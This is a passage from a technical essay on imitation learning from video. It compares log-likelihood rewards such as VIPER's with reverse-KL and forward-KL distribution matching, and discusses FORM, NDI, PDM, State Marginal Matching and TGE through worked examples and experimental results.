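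An agent could exploit this by standing still and then producing one strange frame. If the expert's videos have an average log-probability of −60 and a motionless video has −5, a strange frame with a log-probability of about −55 would make the agent's video count as typical. The reward also wouldn't encourage variety. An agent that repeated a single typical video in every episode would get the maximum reward each time, and the average log-probability over many episodes wouldn't reveal the repetition.

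In Theis's view, probability and typicality both answer the wrong question. They describe x on the assumption that it came from P, the distribution of realistic data, when the question is whether it did. He proposes comparing P with all other computable explanations of x:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A high U means x is unrealistic. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, −log₂ P is 1,000 bits, but a very short program can print the sequence, so U is close to 1,000. For most sequences of fair flips, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself, so U is around zero.

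Nobody can compute K exactly, but an image's compressed file size is a rough substitute. Theis cites work by Serrà and colleagues, who subtracted this size, using a format such as PNG, from the image's negative log-probability. With that correction, the models' bias toward foreign images almost disappeared. This is plausible given how closely likelihood followed file size in the blur experiment. But those images were fixed, and Theis leaves open whether such a correction would still work if images were optimized against it, as they would be in reinforcement learning.

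Scoring one video at a time also makes it hard to detect an agent that always does the same thing. The expert who waits produces a motionless video with probability 0.6% (7.4 bits), so seeing one is not suspicious. A hundred in a row come to 740 bits, but describing them as "never move, 100 times" takes far fewer. Theis therefore extends U to batches of independent samples. As the batch grows, the average score per sample approaches KL(q||p), the reverse KL.

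## The case for matching the expert's distribution

VIPER's derivation also starts from reverse KL. Escontrela and colleagues want the agent's distribution over videos, q, to match the expert model's, p, so they aim to minimize KL(q||p). This objective has two terms, the log-likelihood reward and the agent's entropy. The case for distribution matching depends on how the entropy term changes the optimum.

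### From a divergence to a reward

Since reverse KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, minimizing it means maximizing

−KL(q||p) = E_q[ln p(x)] + H(q)

where E_q is the average over the agent's videos. Both terms split into frames. The log-probability of a video is the sum of VIPER's rewards, and the entropy of the agent's videos is the sum of the average entropies of its frames, each given the earlier ones. The first frame drops out if the agent and the expert start in the same way. That leaves

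−KL(q||p) = Σ_t E_q[ ln p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) + H(X_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) ]

where H(X_{t+1} | …) is the entropy of the agent's next frame. Because entropy is the average of −ln q, paying the agent ln p − ln q for each frame that occurs gives the same expected total. In its actual reward, VIPER replaces the entropy with an exploration bonus, which is a different quantity.

The entropy term reverses the ranking in the coin example, where 1,000 heads had a reward of −511 and a sequence with 600 heads had a reward of −673. An agent that always produces heads has zero entropy, so its total stays at −511. An agent that copies the expert has an entropy of 673, so its total rises to 0, the highest possible value.

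The expert who waits is a harder test. Suppose an agent copies the expert's distribution but leaves out some videos and raises the probability of the rest in proportion. Its reverse KL is −ln of the share of the expert's probability that it keeps. Standing still in every episode keeps 0.6%, for a reverse KL of 5.1. Always starting to move in the first frame, but otherwise keeping the expert's variety, keeps 5%, for a reverse KL of 3.0. Leaving out only the episodes in which the expert fails to finish keeps 98%, for a reverse KL of 0.02, so the agent now does better by performing the task.

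The agent has to vary how it performs the task, however. An agent that finishes the task the same way every time has a reverse KL of at least 27.1, so standing still is the better choice for an agent that can't vary its movements. Even with the expert's timing, an agent beats standing still only if its movements keep about 77% of the expert's probability in each of the 20 moving frames.

Matching also preserves the average task reward without anyone having to specify that reward. If q equals p, any score that depends only on the video has the same average for the agent as for the expert model. If the match is approximate, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two averages to √(KL/2) for any such score between 0 and 1. With a reverse KL of 0.02, the agent's success rate can differ from the expert model's by at most 10 percentage points. The motionless agent's reverse KL of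 5.1 puts the limit above 1, which guarantees nothing. A high log-likelihood doesn't provide a similar guarantee, because the motionless video scores higher than any video of the successful expert.

### How much weight entropy should have

In reverse KL, the entropy has a weight of exactly 1. Suppose we give it some other positive weight β, so that the agent maximizes E_q[ln p(x)] + βH(q). To find the optimum, raise each probability to the power 1/β and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

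p_β(x) = p(x)^(1/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)^(1/β)

Then ln p(x) = β ln p_β(x) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

E_q[ln p(x)] + βH(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q||p_β)

The agent can't influence Z, and the KL is zero only when q equals p_β. So if every q is attainable, the optimal agent's distribution is proportional to p^(1/β). Otherwise, the optimal agent gets as close to p_β as it can in reverse KL.

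If an expert chooses route A 60% of the time and route B the other 40%, the expert's odds of A against B are 1.5 to 1, and the agent's are 1.5^(1/β) to 1.

| Entropy weight β | Optimal odds of A against B | Share of episodes on route A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |

Very large weights push the agent toward choosing both routes equally often.

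A weight of 0.5 can cause a severe error over a long video, even though the error looks mild for a single choice. In the coin example, the agent would average 692 heads in 1,000 flips. About 95% of the expert's sequences have between 570 and 630 heads, but hardly any of the agent's would. In the example of the expert who waits, a weight of 0.5 squares the probability of every video. Squaring reduces the probability of the motionless video far less than that of each finished video, because each finished video is extremely improbable to begin with. The optimal agent would therefore stand still throughout more than 99% of episodes and finish the task in fewer than one in ten million.

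β is easy to change by accident, because rescaling the log-likelihood has the same effect as changing the weight on entropy. If a programmer averages the log-probabilities of a frame's 64 codes instead of summing them, without rescaling the entropy, the effective weight becomes 64. The agent would then take route A 50.2% of the time.

### Action entropy and video entropy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already reward entropy, but usually the entropy of the agent's actions. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm of this kind, pays the agent for choosing its actions less predictably. Reverse KL between videos needs the entropy of the frames. To see how the two are related, measure the joint entropy of the action A and the next frame X′, given the situation x, in two different orders:

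H(A, X′ | x) = H(A | x) + H(X′ | x, A)

H(A, X′ | x) = H(X′ | x) + H(A | x, X′)

Since the left-hand sides are the same,

H(X′ | x) = H(A | x) + H(X′ | x, A) − H(A | x, X′)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the agent's choice. The second is environmental noise, the uncertainty about the next frame that remains once the action is known. The third is the uncertainty about which action the agent took that remains once both frames are known.

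An algorithm that rewards only action entropy omits the noise term, which can make the agent avoid situations that the expert often enters. In the example where the expert kicks a ball in 95% of episodes, kicking has a noise term of 4.15, so the optimal agent never kicks without an entropy term. With action entropy alone, it kicks in 23% of episodes. With the full entropy of the video, the noise term cancels the penalty for unpredictable results, and the agent kicks in 95% of episodes, as the expert does.

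Noise has a larger effect when it accumulates. An expert might cross a yard on gravel half the time and on concrete the other half, with the stones settling in one of eight equally likely ways in each of 50 frames on gravel. The gravel would then lower the log-likelihood by 50 ln 8, or about 104, while choosing between the two paths would add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, of action entropy. The agent would therefore almost never take the gravel path.

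Omitting the third term causes a different error. Suppose the agent has ten buttons, nine of which take it along route A and one along route B. Randomizing among those nine raises action entropy without changing the video, so the optimal agent would take route A in 93% of episodes instead of 60%.

This helps explain why VIPER favors predictable outcomes. Escontrela and colleagues name two possible causes, a random environment and a demonstrator with noisy behavior. Reverse KL with its full entropy term doesn't favor predictable outcomes, provided that the agent's environment is as noisy as the expert's. Action entropy could compensate for the demonstrator's noise, but not for the environment's.

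Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, built an algorithm on the same decomposition. Soft Actor-Critic supplies the action entropy, and the reward supplies the rest:

reward = ln p(next state | state) − ln(density of next state given state and action) + ln(density of action given both states)

The first model learns from the expert's recordings, and the other two learn from the agent's own experience. Together the models also provide an estimate of the reverse KL, which can be used to pick the best version of the agent without seeing the task reward. In tests on simulated robots, with three training runs per setting and ten test episodes per trained agent, the method matched or beat three others in all but three settings, two with a humanoid and one with a two-legged walker.

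Using action entropy alone can be reasonable, but it optimizes something other than the reverse KL. In *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, He and colleagues (2021) estimate the density of the expert's state-action pairs, up to a constant factor, then train the agent on the log of this density plus the agent's action entropy. They show that this minimizes an upper bound on the reverse KL between occupancy measures. The bound leaves out how widely the agent's states are spread, so the policy that minimizes it may not minimize the reverse KL.

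### Why the reward has to change

The expert model p can stay frozen, but q changes whenever the agent does. In the two-route example, the reward for a route is the log of the expert's frequency divided by the agent's. If the agent takes route A in 90% of episodes, the reward is ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, for A and +1.39 for B. At 30%, it is +0.69 for A and −0.56 for B. The same behavior can therefore bring a reward early in training and a penalty later. Both rewards are zero only when the frequencies match.

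This changing reward is the main drawback of distribution matching. A fixed reward always has a deterministic optimum, so it can't keep the agent at 60%. But if the trainer updates the reward only after the agent has fully adapted to it, the agent may switch back and forth between the routes. Suppose the agent takes only route A in the first round of training. A model fitted to that round gives B almost no probability, so B earns a very large reward and the agent switches to it. After the next update, the agent switches back.

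State Marginal Matching, the method of Lee and colleagues, handles this with a procedure from game theory, fictitious play. It works with individual states instead of whole videos, and its reward is

r(s) = ln p*(s) − ln ρ(s)

where p* is the target distribution and ρ(s) is how often the agent visits state s. A density model estimates ρ from the states that all the policies so far have visited, not only the latest one. The next policy trains against an average of the density models.

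In the two-route example, after one round on A and one on B, the average is 50% A. That is below the target, so the reward is higher for A and the agent takes A. The average rises to 67%, so the reward becomes higher for B, and a round on B brings the average back to 50%. Another round on A brings it to 60%. Every policy still takes only one route, but the average settles near the target. The method therefore returns the whole collection of policies rather than the last one, and picks one at random at the start of each episode.

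Lee and colleagues also describe a version that trains several policies side by side. Each gets an extra reward for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting, which encourages the policies to divide the target distribution among themselves.

They tested the idea in a small grid of cells where they could calculate every quantity exactly. Movement was random most of the time, and one cell, where two hallways met, had an adjustable amount of noise. State Marginal Matching visited all cells equally often, as its target required, while agents trained on action entropy, visit counts or prediction errors favored the noisy part of the grid. Without averaging over past rounds, the State Marginal Matching agent alternated between the left and right halves.

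In a larger test, a simulated gripper had to find unknown goals with a block on a table. State Marginal Matching had a success rate 20% higher than the next best method, and it matched that method's performance with a quarter as many episodes. Without the averaging, it did about as well as the next best method. These experiments support the procedure more than its use in imitation, because the researchers wrote the target distributions themselves, usually uniform with some restrictions, whereas an imitator has to learn its target from demonstrations.

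### Replacing the entropy with a bound

Neural Density Imitation, or NDI, does learn its target. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, fit a density model to the expert's state-action pairs, so they need the expert's actions as well as its states. The log of this density is a fixed reward. To get the reverse KL between occupancy measures, they would have to add the entropy of the agent's own occupancy measure, which they can't compute directly. They use a lower bound instead:

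H(ρ) ≥ H(s₀) + (1 + γ) H(π) + γ Σ_t γ^t I(s_{t+1}; s_t)

Here s₀ is the starting state, γ is the discount factor and H(π) is the discounted entropy of the agent's actions. I is a lower-bound estimate of the mutual information between successive states, which measures how much knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next.

The entropy of the next state is the part that the current state explains, which is the mutual information, plus the part that remains unpredictable. NDI replaces the unpredictable part with the entropy of the agent's actions. By the identity above, this gives a lower bound when the environmental noise is at least as large as the uncertainty about which action the agent took. If the environment is deterministic and every action leads to a different state, both are zero and the bound is exact. In a noisy environment, the bound omits the noise, and the agent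 may again avoid situations that the expert enters.

Mutual information has an advantage over action entropy alone. Kim and colleagues give the example of a video game that requires a long series of deliberate moves to open new levels. An agent that maximizes only action entropy presses buttons at random and almost never reaches them. The mutual information term rewards the agent for reaching states where its behavior is still fairly predictable, such as a level it has rarely seen.

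The main experiment used five simulated robots, with one expert demonstration for each. Kim and colleagues repeated it five times with different demonstrations and compared NDI with four other methods: behavior cloning, two adversarial methods (GAIL and ValueDICE) and RED, which rewards the agent for staying where the expert has been. The scores are average task rewards.

| Robot | Expert | NDI, energy-based density model | NDI, autoregressive density model | Best of the other methods |
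|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,567 | 3,458 | 3,288 | 3,261 (GAIL) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,142 | 4,511 | 4,119 | 3,456 (ValueDICE) |
| Walker | 5,006 | 5,061 | 4,518 | 3,957 (GAIL) |
| Ant | 4,362 | 4,293 | 555 | 2,299 (GAIL) |
| Humanoid | 5,417 | 5,305 | 6,088 | 364 (ValueDICE) |

With the energy-based model, which learns the density only up to a constant factor, NDI reached roughly the expert's level on every robot. Its lead over the other methods was largest on the humanoid, where none of them reached a tenth of the expert's score. NDI also needed only about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as GAIL.

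The failure on Ant shows that an entropy term doesn't make up for a bad expert model. The autoregressive model had learned peaks where the expert's distribution had none, and the agents converged to them. Even an agent that matched this model perfectly would have imitated the expert poorly.

The table shows how well the robots did their tasks, not how closely they matched the expert. On HalfCheetah, NDI scored higher than the expert, which a perfect copy would not do on average. The result also depended on the weight of the mutual information term. If an expert has only one good way to run, a method that always picks the most common behavior may do as well as one that reproduces every behavior at the right frequency.

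### A second model for the agent

FORM, short for Future Observation Reward Model, comes closest to VIPER with the entropy term left in. It needs no expert actions. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, train one model to predict the expert's next observation and a second to predict the agent's. The reward is the difference:

reward = ln p(next observation | current observation) − ln q̂(next observation | current observation)

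where q̂ is the second model's estimate of q. The expert's model trains first and stays fixed. The agent's model keeps learning from new experience while the policy trains. Neither model sees actions, so both predict the combined effect of the policy and the environment. That includes environmental noise, so FORM estimates the full entropy of the next observation without having to split it into three terms.

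Details that are equally unpredictable for the agent and the expert also cancel. For example, a light flickering at random in the background lowers the log-likelihood under both models by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. With VIPER's log-likelihood reward alone, the agent would have a reason to turn away from the light.

One might expect the dependence of q on the policy to complicate training, because changing the policy also changes the reward. Jaegle and colleagues prove that it adds nothing to the average gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. The gradient of Σ q ln q has two parts:

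Σ (∇q) ln q + Σ q (∇ ln q)

The second part equals Σ ∇q, the gradient of the total probability. Since the total is always 1, this part is zero. The learner can therefore treat the reward as fixed during each update and recalculate it for the next. The proof assumes that q̂ describes the current agent, but in practice the model lags behind the agent because it trains partly on stored experience from slightly older versions of the policy.

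The experiments covered 13 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to control. Each task had 1,000 demonstrations, and the researchers trained each method three times. FORM reached between 78% and 99% of the expert's score. In its basic form, GAIfO, a version of the adversarial method GAIL that uses only observations, reached less than 1% of the expert's score on all three humanoid tasks. But with a penalty that keeps its discriminator smooth, GAIfO reached 93% to 99% on those tasks and did about as well as FORM overall.

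The difference became clearer when the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the observations, using a random pattern of zeros and ones that stayed the same throughout each episode. The expert's recordings contained only a limited set of patterns, while the agent could encounter any. Eight added numbers give 256 possible patterns, and FORM still performed well when the recordings contained only ten of them. With that few patterns, GAIfO's performance had dropped a lot, even with the smoothness penalty.

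Jaegle and colleagues argue that a discriminator can use an unfamiliar pattern to recognize the agent, whatever the agent does. FORM predicts the next observation from the current one, which already contains the pattern, so it damages the prediction less. This advantage comes from how FORM estimates the ratio of p to q and isn't evidence that reverse KL is a better aim than the alternatives.

Because FORM's reward already includes the full entropy, a learning algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic would count the action entropy twice, as Boborzi and colleagues point out. In the two-route example, where each route reveals the choice that led to it, this is the same as setting β to 2, so the agent would take route A only 55% of the time. In their experiments, the double counting made FORM learn less efficiently than their own method.

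### Estimating the ratio directly

A discriminator avoids the need for two separate models. If it trains on equal numbers of samples from the expert and the agent, its best possible estimate of the probability that a sample came from the expert is

D = p / (p + q)

so ln[D/(1 − D)] = ln(p/q), the same reward as before. This quantity is the discriminator's logit, the number that the network produces before converting it into a probability. For a state that the expert visits three times as often as the agent, D is 0.75 and the logit is ln 3, or 1.10.

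In practice, the discriminator may find a detail that perfectly separates the agent from the expert. Everything the agent does then gets a very low score, and small improvements barely change it. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this happened to Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), the adversarial method they compared with VIPER. AMP did far worse with videos from many tasks than with videos from only one, possibly because the discriminator classified all frames from the current task as the agent's.

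Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy for legged robots called Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching (*PDM*). The robots learn from recordings of human movement, which software adapts to the robot's body. The adapted motion can include feet that slide or sink into the floor. No physical robot can reproduce these errors, so they make the agent's motion easy to tell apart from the recording. PDM trains two policies at once. A tracking policy follows the recording frame by frame in a physics simulation. The second policy, which will later control the robot, performs a task without seeing the recording. The discriminator compares motion from these two policies, so all of its samples obey the same physics. Both distributions can now change during training, and the discriminator has to adapt to both.

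The main comparison with AMP used 12 motion clips on three simulated bodies, with three training runs per configuration. PDM followed the reference motion more closely than AMP on 7 clips. A third method trained a tracking policy, recorded its motion and used the recording as a fixed target. This method beat AMP on 6 clips and was the most accurate of the three on the hardest ones, the cartwheels and kicks. So a target motion that the robot can physically perform seems to help with difficult clips, but the comparison doesn't show that the target has to keep changing.

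On all 12 clips, PDM had the smallest gap between the average discriminator logits of expert and agent samples. With an ideal discriminator, this gap is the sum of the forward and reverse KL. Each method had its own discriminator, so the comparison is only rough.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze a trained tracking policy and varied the random noise in its actions, while keeping a second policy's noise level at 0.05. The two policies were hardest for the discriminator to tell apart when their noise levels were equal, and easy to tell apart when the tracking policy had no noise. But the second policy followed the reference motion most accurately when the tracking policy's noise was 0.03. The experiment used only one running clip, but its results fit the theory that a noisy agent can't match a target that never varies, and that the closest match doesn't necessarily give the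 best performance.

Controlled by a PDM policy, a real humanoid robot about 1.5 meters tall climbed onto a 0.56-meter platform, although the reference motion was for a 0.40-meter one. With other policies, the robot got up after a fall and performed a forward flip. These policies also received task rewards, so their success isn't due to distribution matching alone.

PDM did not always reproduce the whole distribution either. Zhang and colleagues report that the second policy may show only a narrow part of the behavior in the reference clips, and that it often left out key moments of the flip. Their rewards also differ from the exact log-ratio. On the real robot, they used a clipped version that is never negative, because negative rewards can encourage the agent to end episodes early. In the comparison with AMP, they used −ln(1 − D), which corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead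 of reverse KL. The collapse is therefore not a clean test of reverse KL.

### What a changing reward costs

Training two policies from scratch made each iteration of PDM take 1.5 to 2 times as long as training one. FORM trains only one policy but also has to keep training a second predictive model, and it recalculates the reward for stored experience each time the learner uses it. VIPER can calculate a log-likelihood once and store it with the frame, because p never changes.

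A second model adds a second source of error. When the agent reaches a situation for the first time, q̂ may be too low, which makes the reward too high until q̂ is updated. The expert model can fail in the same situation. Jaegle and colleagues found that moderate regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, was important for useful expert models. They suspect it keeps ln p from becoming extremely negative on unfamiliar observations. The expert model's fit to its training data was a poor guide to how well the agent would later imitate, so they had to train the agent to find out.

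The robots in the NDI, FORM and PDM experiments learned from measurements such as joint angles and velocities rather than video, so the experiments don't show how hard distribution matching is on video. FORM's observations contained at most 78 numbers, apart from the added patterns. A frame in VIPER's DeepMind Control Suite experiments has 64 × 64 pixels, which the video model compresses to 64 codes. To estimate the agent's entropy as FORM does, VIPER would need a second video model that learned from the agent's frames throughout training. Jaegle and colleagues expect that moving from internal measurements to pixels would require larger and more complex models and would bring further difficulties.

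## The case for settling on one expert behavior

The extra work of matching the expert's distribution is worthwhile only if the agent needs the expert's variety of behavior. When several routes lead to the goal and the expert has no reason to prefer one, an agent that masters a single route can do the task.

### One way around a tree

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue for settling on one behavior in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, using demonstrations of steering around a tree. The expert turns left half the time and right half the time. The agent's policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, so it steers at one preferred angle plus random noise and can't represent two separate turns. Behavior cloning, which minimizes forward KL, puts the preferred angle halfway between the turns, and the agent drives into the tree. With reverse KL, the agent turns to the same side every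 time. An earlier method, InfoGAIL, tries to learn a policy for each kind of turn, but Ke and colleagues expect this to take too long when there are many kinds.

Their smallest experiment has a single decision with three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The agent has only three policies available: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that chooses a and b with probability 0.28 each and c with probability 0.44. The experiment also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimizes. It averages the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint, (p + q)/2. The divergences work out as follows:

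| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Mixed | 0.580 | 0.184 | infinite |

Only reverse KL rules out the mixed policy, which 44% of the time takes an action the expert never takes. Under Jensen–Shannon, the mixed policy is slightly better than "always a". The two would tie if the mixed policy chose a and b with probability 0.25 each, and "always a" would be better if those probabilities were lower.

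Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3 × 3 grid where the center cell was undesirable and the agent's moves had some random error. They calculated the exact divergence for every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL kept to one of the expert's routes, while the best policies under the other two divergences blended the routes, which was unsafe. Training from samples gave similar results in both environments.

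Ke and colleagues also tested reverse KL on six simulated robots. It reached a higher task reward than GAIL on three of them and a similar one on the other three. But these experts had been trained by reinforcement learning and had only one way of moving, so the agents never had to choose between behaviors. Both methods also tended to get stuck, so the researchers mixed in the true task reward with a weight of 0.2. An imitator that learns from video alone wouldn't have that reward.

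Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, make the safety argument more generally. To make every demonstration likely, an agent trained with forward KL may have to put most of its probability on behavior the expert never shows, which can be dangerous. An agent trained with reverse KL may show less variety than the expert, but it avoids behavior that differs greatly from the demonstrations, which matters more than variety for a robot near people.

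The agent's safety in practice depends on the estimate of p. The infinite penalty in the table requires knowing that the expert never chooses c, and a finite set of demonstrations can't establish that. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of reverse KL is only a lower bound, and that an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples. They suggest adding a separate penalty for things the expert is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles.

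### A good peak is not always the highest one

Reverse KL leads to a single route only when the agent can't match the expert. If the agent in the three-action experiment could toss a fair coin between a and b, doing so would give a divergence of zero under all three measures. Arenz and Neumann point out more generally that every divergence has the same optimum when an exact match is possible, and that the choice between divergences matters because policies are often restricted, for example to a Gaussian.

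Later work has loosened this restriction. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose reverse KL partly because of Ke and colleagues' argument for mode seeking. But their method trains a weighted collection of policies and draws one at random at the start of each episode. If one policy turned left and another turned right, the collection could reproduce both of the expert's turns, and minimizing reverse KL would then favor using both.

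So the argument supports choosing one good group of behaviors when the agent can't represent them all. It doesn't support maximizing ln p, which can favor a behavior the expert rarely shows. Suppose the expert passes the tree on the left in 49.5% of episodes, passes it on the right in 49.5%, and stops in front of it in 1%. Each side has 1,000 equally likely paths that differ slightly in steering, while stopping always looks the same, so the most likely single video shows the expert stopping.

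| Agent's behavior | Average ln p | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Left, using all 1,000 paths equally | −7.6 | 0.7 |
| Left, always on the same path | −7.6 | 7.6 |
| Always stops | −4.6 | 4.6 |

The log-likelihood reward is highest for stopping, because the video of the stopped car is about 20 times more probable than any one video of a car passing the tree. Reverse KL is much lower for an agent that always goes left than for one that stops, provided it keeps the small variations in steering. Always choosing one of two equally common sides adds only ln 2 (about 0.7) to the reverse KL, while dropping the steering variations as well adds another 6.9.

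This difference doesn't appear in Ke and colleagues' tree example because the agent's policy is a Gaussian of fixed width. All Gaussians of the same width have the same entropy, so for a single decision, minimizing reverse KL and maximizing the average log-likelihood lead to the same policy. The fixed noise also keeps the agent from settling on a very narrow peak. If the agent can reduce its own noise, the log-likelihood reward favors doing so, and the two objectives lead to different policies.

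### When less variety improves the score

An agent that concentrates on the expert's most common behavior can do the task better than the expert. Kim and colleagues saw this when they varied the weight on the mutual-information part of NDI's entropy bound.

The table gives the average task reward, with the divergence from the expert's policy in parentheses. This divergence is the reverse KL between the agent's and the expert's action distributions, averaged over the situations the agent visited. Kim and colleagues scaled it so that a random policy scores 1.

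| Robot | Expert | Weight 0.0001 | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,567 | 3,506 (0.15) | 3,458 (0.11) | 1,057 (0.78) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,142 | 5,697 (0.32) | 4,511 (0.17) | 103 (1.41) |
| Walker | 5,006 | 5,171 (0.25) | 5,061 (0.22) | 2,710 (0.41) |
| Ant | 4,362 | 4,158 (0.51) | 4,293 (0.32) | −1,021 (2.41) |
| Humanoid | 5,417 | 5,752 (0.41) | 5,305 (0.12) | 142 (0.89) |

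With the lowest weight, HalfCheetah scored 38% more than the expert, but its divergence from the expert was nearly twice as high as with the middle weight. With the highest weight, the mutual-information reward dominated, and the robot hardly made any progress. On the other four robots, scores with the lowest and middle weights differed by less than the spread between training runs. The average divergence was higher with the lowest weight on all five robots.

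Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores to the agent concentrating on the mode of the expert's behavior. This helps in these tasks because the task reward and the expert's density both rise with forward speed. They checked the link between speed and density by scoring random states with the learned density model. Faster states had higher density on four of the five robots, but on the humanoid this held only for states from the demonstrations.

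The same reasoning shows when concentrating on the mode will help in other tasks. With an entropy weight of β, the optimal distribution is proportional to p^(1/β), and a standard result gives the effect of sharpening it:

change in average task reward per unit increase in 1/β = Cov(task reward, ln p)

The covariance is taken under the agent's current distribution. If more probable behavior also scores higher, lowering β raises the score. Suppose an expert runs at 6 meters per second 60% of the time and at 3 otherwise. The expert averages 4.8, while an agent that always copies the more common speed runs at 6. If the expert instead runs at 3 meters per second 60% of the time, it averages 4.2 and the agent runs at only 3. For the expert who waits, the most probable video shows no movement, so seeking the mode lowers the success rate from 98% to zero.

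NDI's result also doesn't isolate the effect of log-likelihood, because even at the lowest mutual-information weight the agent was rewarded for the entropy of its actions, and the software adjusted the size of that reward automatically. Reducing the mutual-information weight wasn't the only way to beat the expert. With 25 demonstrations instead of one, the agent scored 5,718 on HalfCheetah at the middle weight.

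### A recent reward with no entropy term

Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, come closer to using log-likelihood alone. Their method, TGE, learns from a single expert episode without actions and a large fixed dataset of other behavior. The agent can't practice in the environment. First, a diffusion model learns to reconstruct noisy trajectories from the dataset. Part of this model then serves as an encoder that turns each 32-step segment of states into an embedding, and the reward depends on the distances d₁, …, d₁₀ from a segment's embedding to the ten nearest expert embeddings:

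reward = −(1/10) Σ ln(1 + d_k)

The formula comes from a standard way of estimating density from samples. If a small sphere around a point contains several expert samples, the expert's density there is high. The estimated log-density falls as the logarithm of the sphere's radius rises, so a segment close to its expert neighbors gets a high reward.

Qu and colleagues say they aim to match the expert's distribution, but they set out to minimize the cross-entropy, which leaves out the agent's entropy. An agent that could produce any segment would therefore do best by repeating the one closest to its expert neighbors.

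In the main experiments, Qu and colleagues used ReBRAC, which keeps the agent close to recorded behavior by penalizing the squared difference between its actions and those in the dataset. They made this penalty stronger for segments that resemble the expert's. However, the penalty doesn't reward variety. If the dataset contains equal numbers of left and right turns from the same position, the squared penalty is smallest when the agent steers straight ahead into the tree.

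In one test, the dataset came from a medium-quality policy and contained no expert episodes. TGE had the highest average score of the six methods on all four simulated robots. It scored 124 on Ant, close to the expert's 131, but only 48 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 89. Much of this performance comes from the restraint, since ReBRAC still scored 93 on Ant and 43 on HalfCheetah when Qu and colleagues replaced the reward with a constant.

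The reward mattered much more when the dataset was mostly random behavior with 30 unlabeled expert episodes mixed in. On HalfCheetah, the constant reward then scored 2 and TGE's reward scored 90. Strengthening the penalty for expert-like segments also helped, since TGE scored only 67 with the same penalty for all segments.

TGE did much worse on a task in which a simulated hand had to open a door. When cloned policies generated part of the dataset, TGE scored 11, while the best competing method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may reflect the phase of the task more than its success. A failed attempt to turn the handle can look more like a successful one than like walking through the door, so the agent can earn a high reward without opening it. With human demonstrations in the dataset instead, TGE scored 101.

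These scores show that a reward without an entropy term can work when the learning algorithm keeps the agent close to recorded behavior. Qu and colleagues measured only task performance, so the scores don't show whether the agent lost variety. The single expert episode also gave the agent little variety to reproduce.

### What the agent gives up

Settling on one route is safe only if that route is good. Ke and colleagues mostly consider tasks with several near-optimal solutions, but they also mention experts who differ in skill. Suppose half the demonstrations come from a driver who always gets past the tree and half from one who succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that matches both succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that settles on one driver may pick the worse one, because reverse KL is the same for either choice. If the less skilled driver supplied slightly more than half the demonstrations,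 copying that driver would give the lower reverse KL.

Sometimes an application needs the variety. For example, imitating agents could act as the other drivers in a simulator for testing self-driving cars. If one real driver in ten overtakes on the right but the agents always overtake on the left, the simulator would never test how the car responds to being overtaken on the right.

A single route is also a weakness if something blocks it. An agent that has only ever passed on the left may be unable to pass on the right, and if it always goes left, it will fail every time the left is blocked. An agent that has practiced both routes can learn to switch when it sees the obstacle. If it ignores the obstacle and picks a side at random, it will still hit the obstacle half the time, but it will find the open side after a few attempts.

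Finally, the peak may not match the expert's behavior, as with NDI's autoregressive density model for Ant. Even with 25 demonstrations, the agent scored only 1,023, compared with 4,362 for the expert. Starting from a policy trained with behavior cloning raised the score to 4,014 with just one demonstration. The agent probably stayed near a good peak because it started there, rather than because that peak had the highest reward. However, behavior cloning needs the expert's actions, so an agent that learns only from video can't start this way directly.

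## The case for covering all expert behavior, and whether the direction of the divergence decides

Reverse KL hardly penalizes an agent for dropping routes the expert rarely took. Suppose an expert driver makes an emergency stop in one episode in a thousand. An agent that never makes the stop but otherwise drives exactly like the expert has a reverse KL of about 0.001, while its forward KL is infinite. Anyone who needs the agent to keep those stops has a reason to prefer forward KL.

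The penalty is infinite only if the agent never makes the stop. If the agent makes it once in a million episodes, a thousand times less often than the expert, its forward KL is just 0.006. Forward KL keeps rare behavior from vanishing, but it only weakly constrains how often the behavior appears.

### What forward KL needs

Forward KL splits into two terms:

KL(p||q) = −E_p[ln q(x)] − H(p)

The agent can't influence H(p), so it can only raise the average of ln q over the expert's videos. Computing that average takes samples from the expert and the agent's own density q at each of them. For language models, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies the samples as the obstacle, because the target there is a formula that nobody can feasibly sample from. An imitator already has samples in the expert's clips, but q is hard to compute because the probability that the agent would produce a given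 clip depends on the environment as well as the policy. Behavior cloning avoids this problem because the environment's probabilities cancel when the expert's actions are known, but they don't cancel with video alone.

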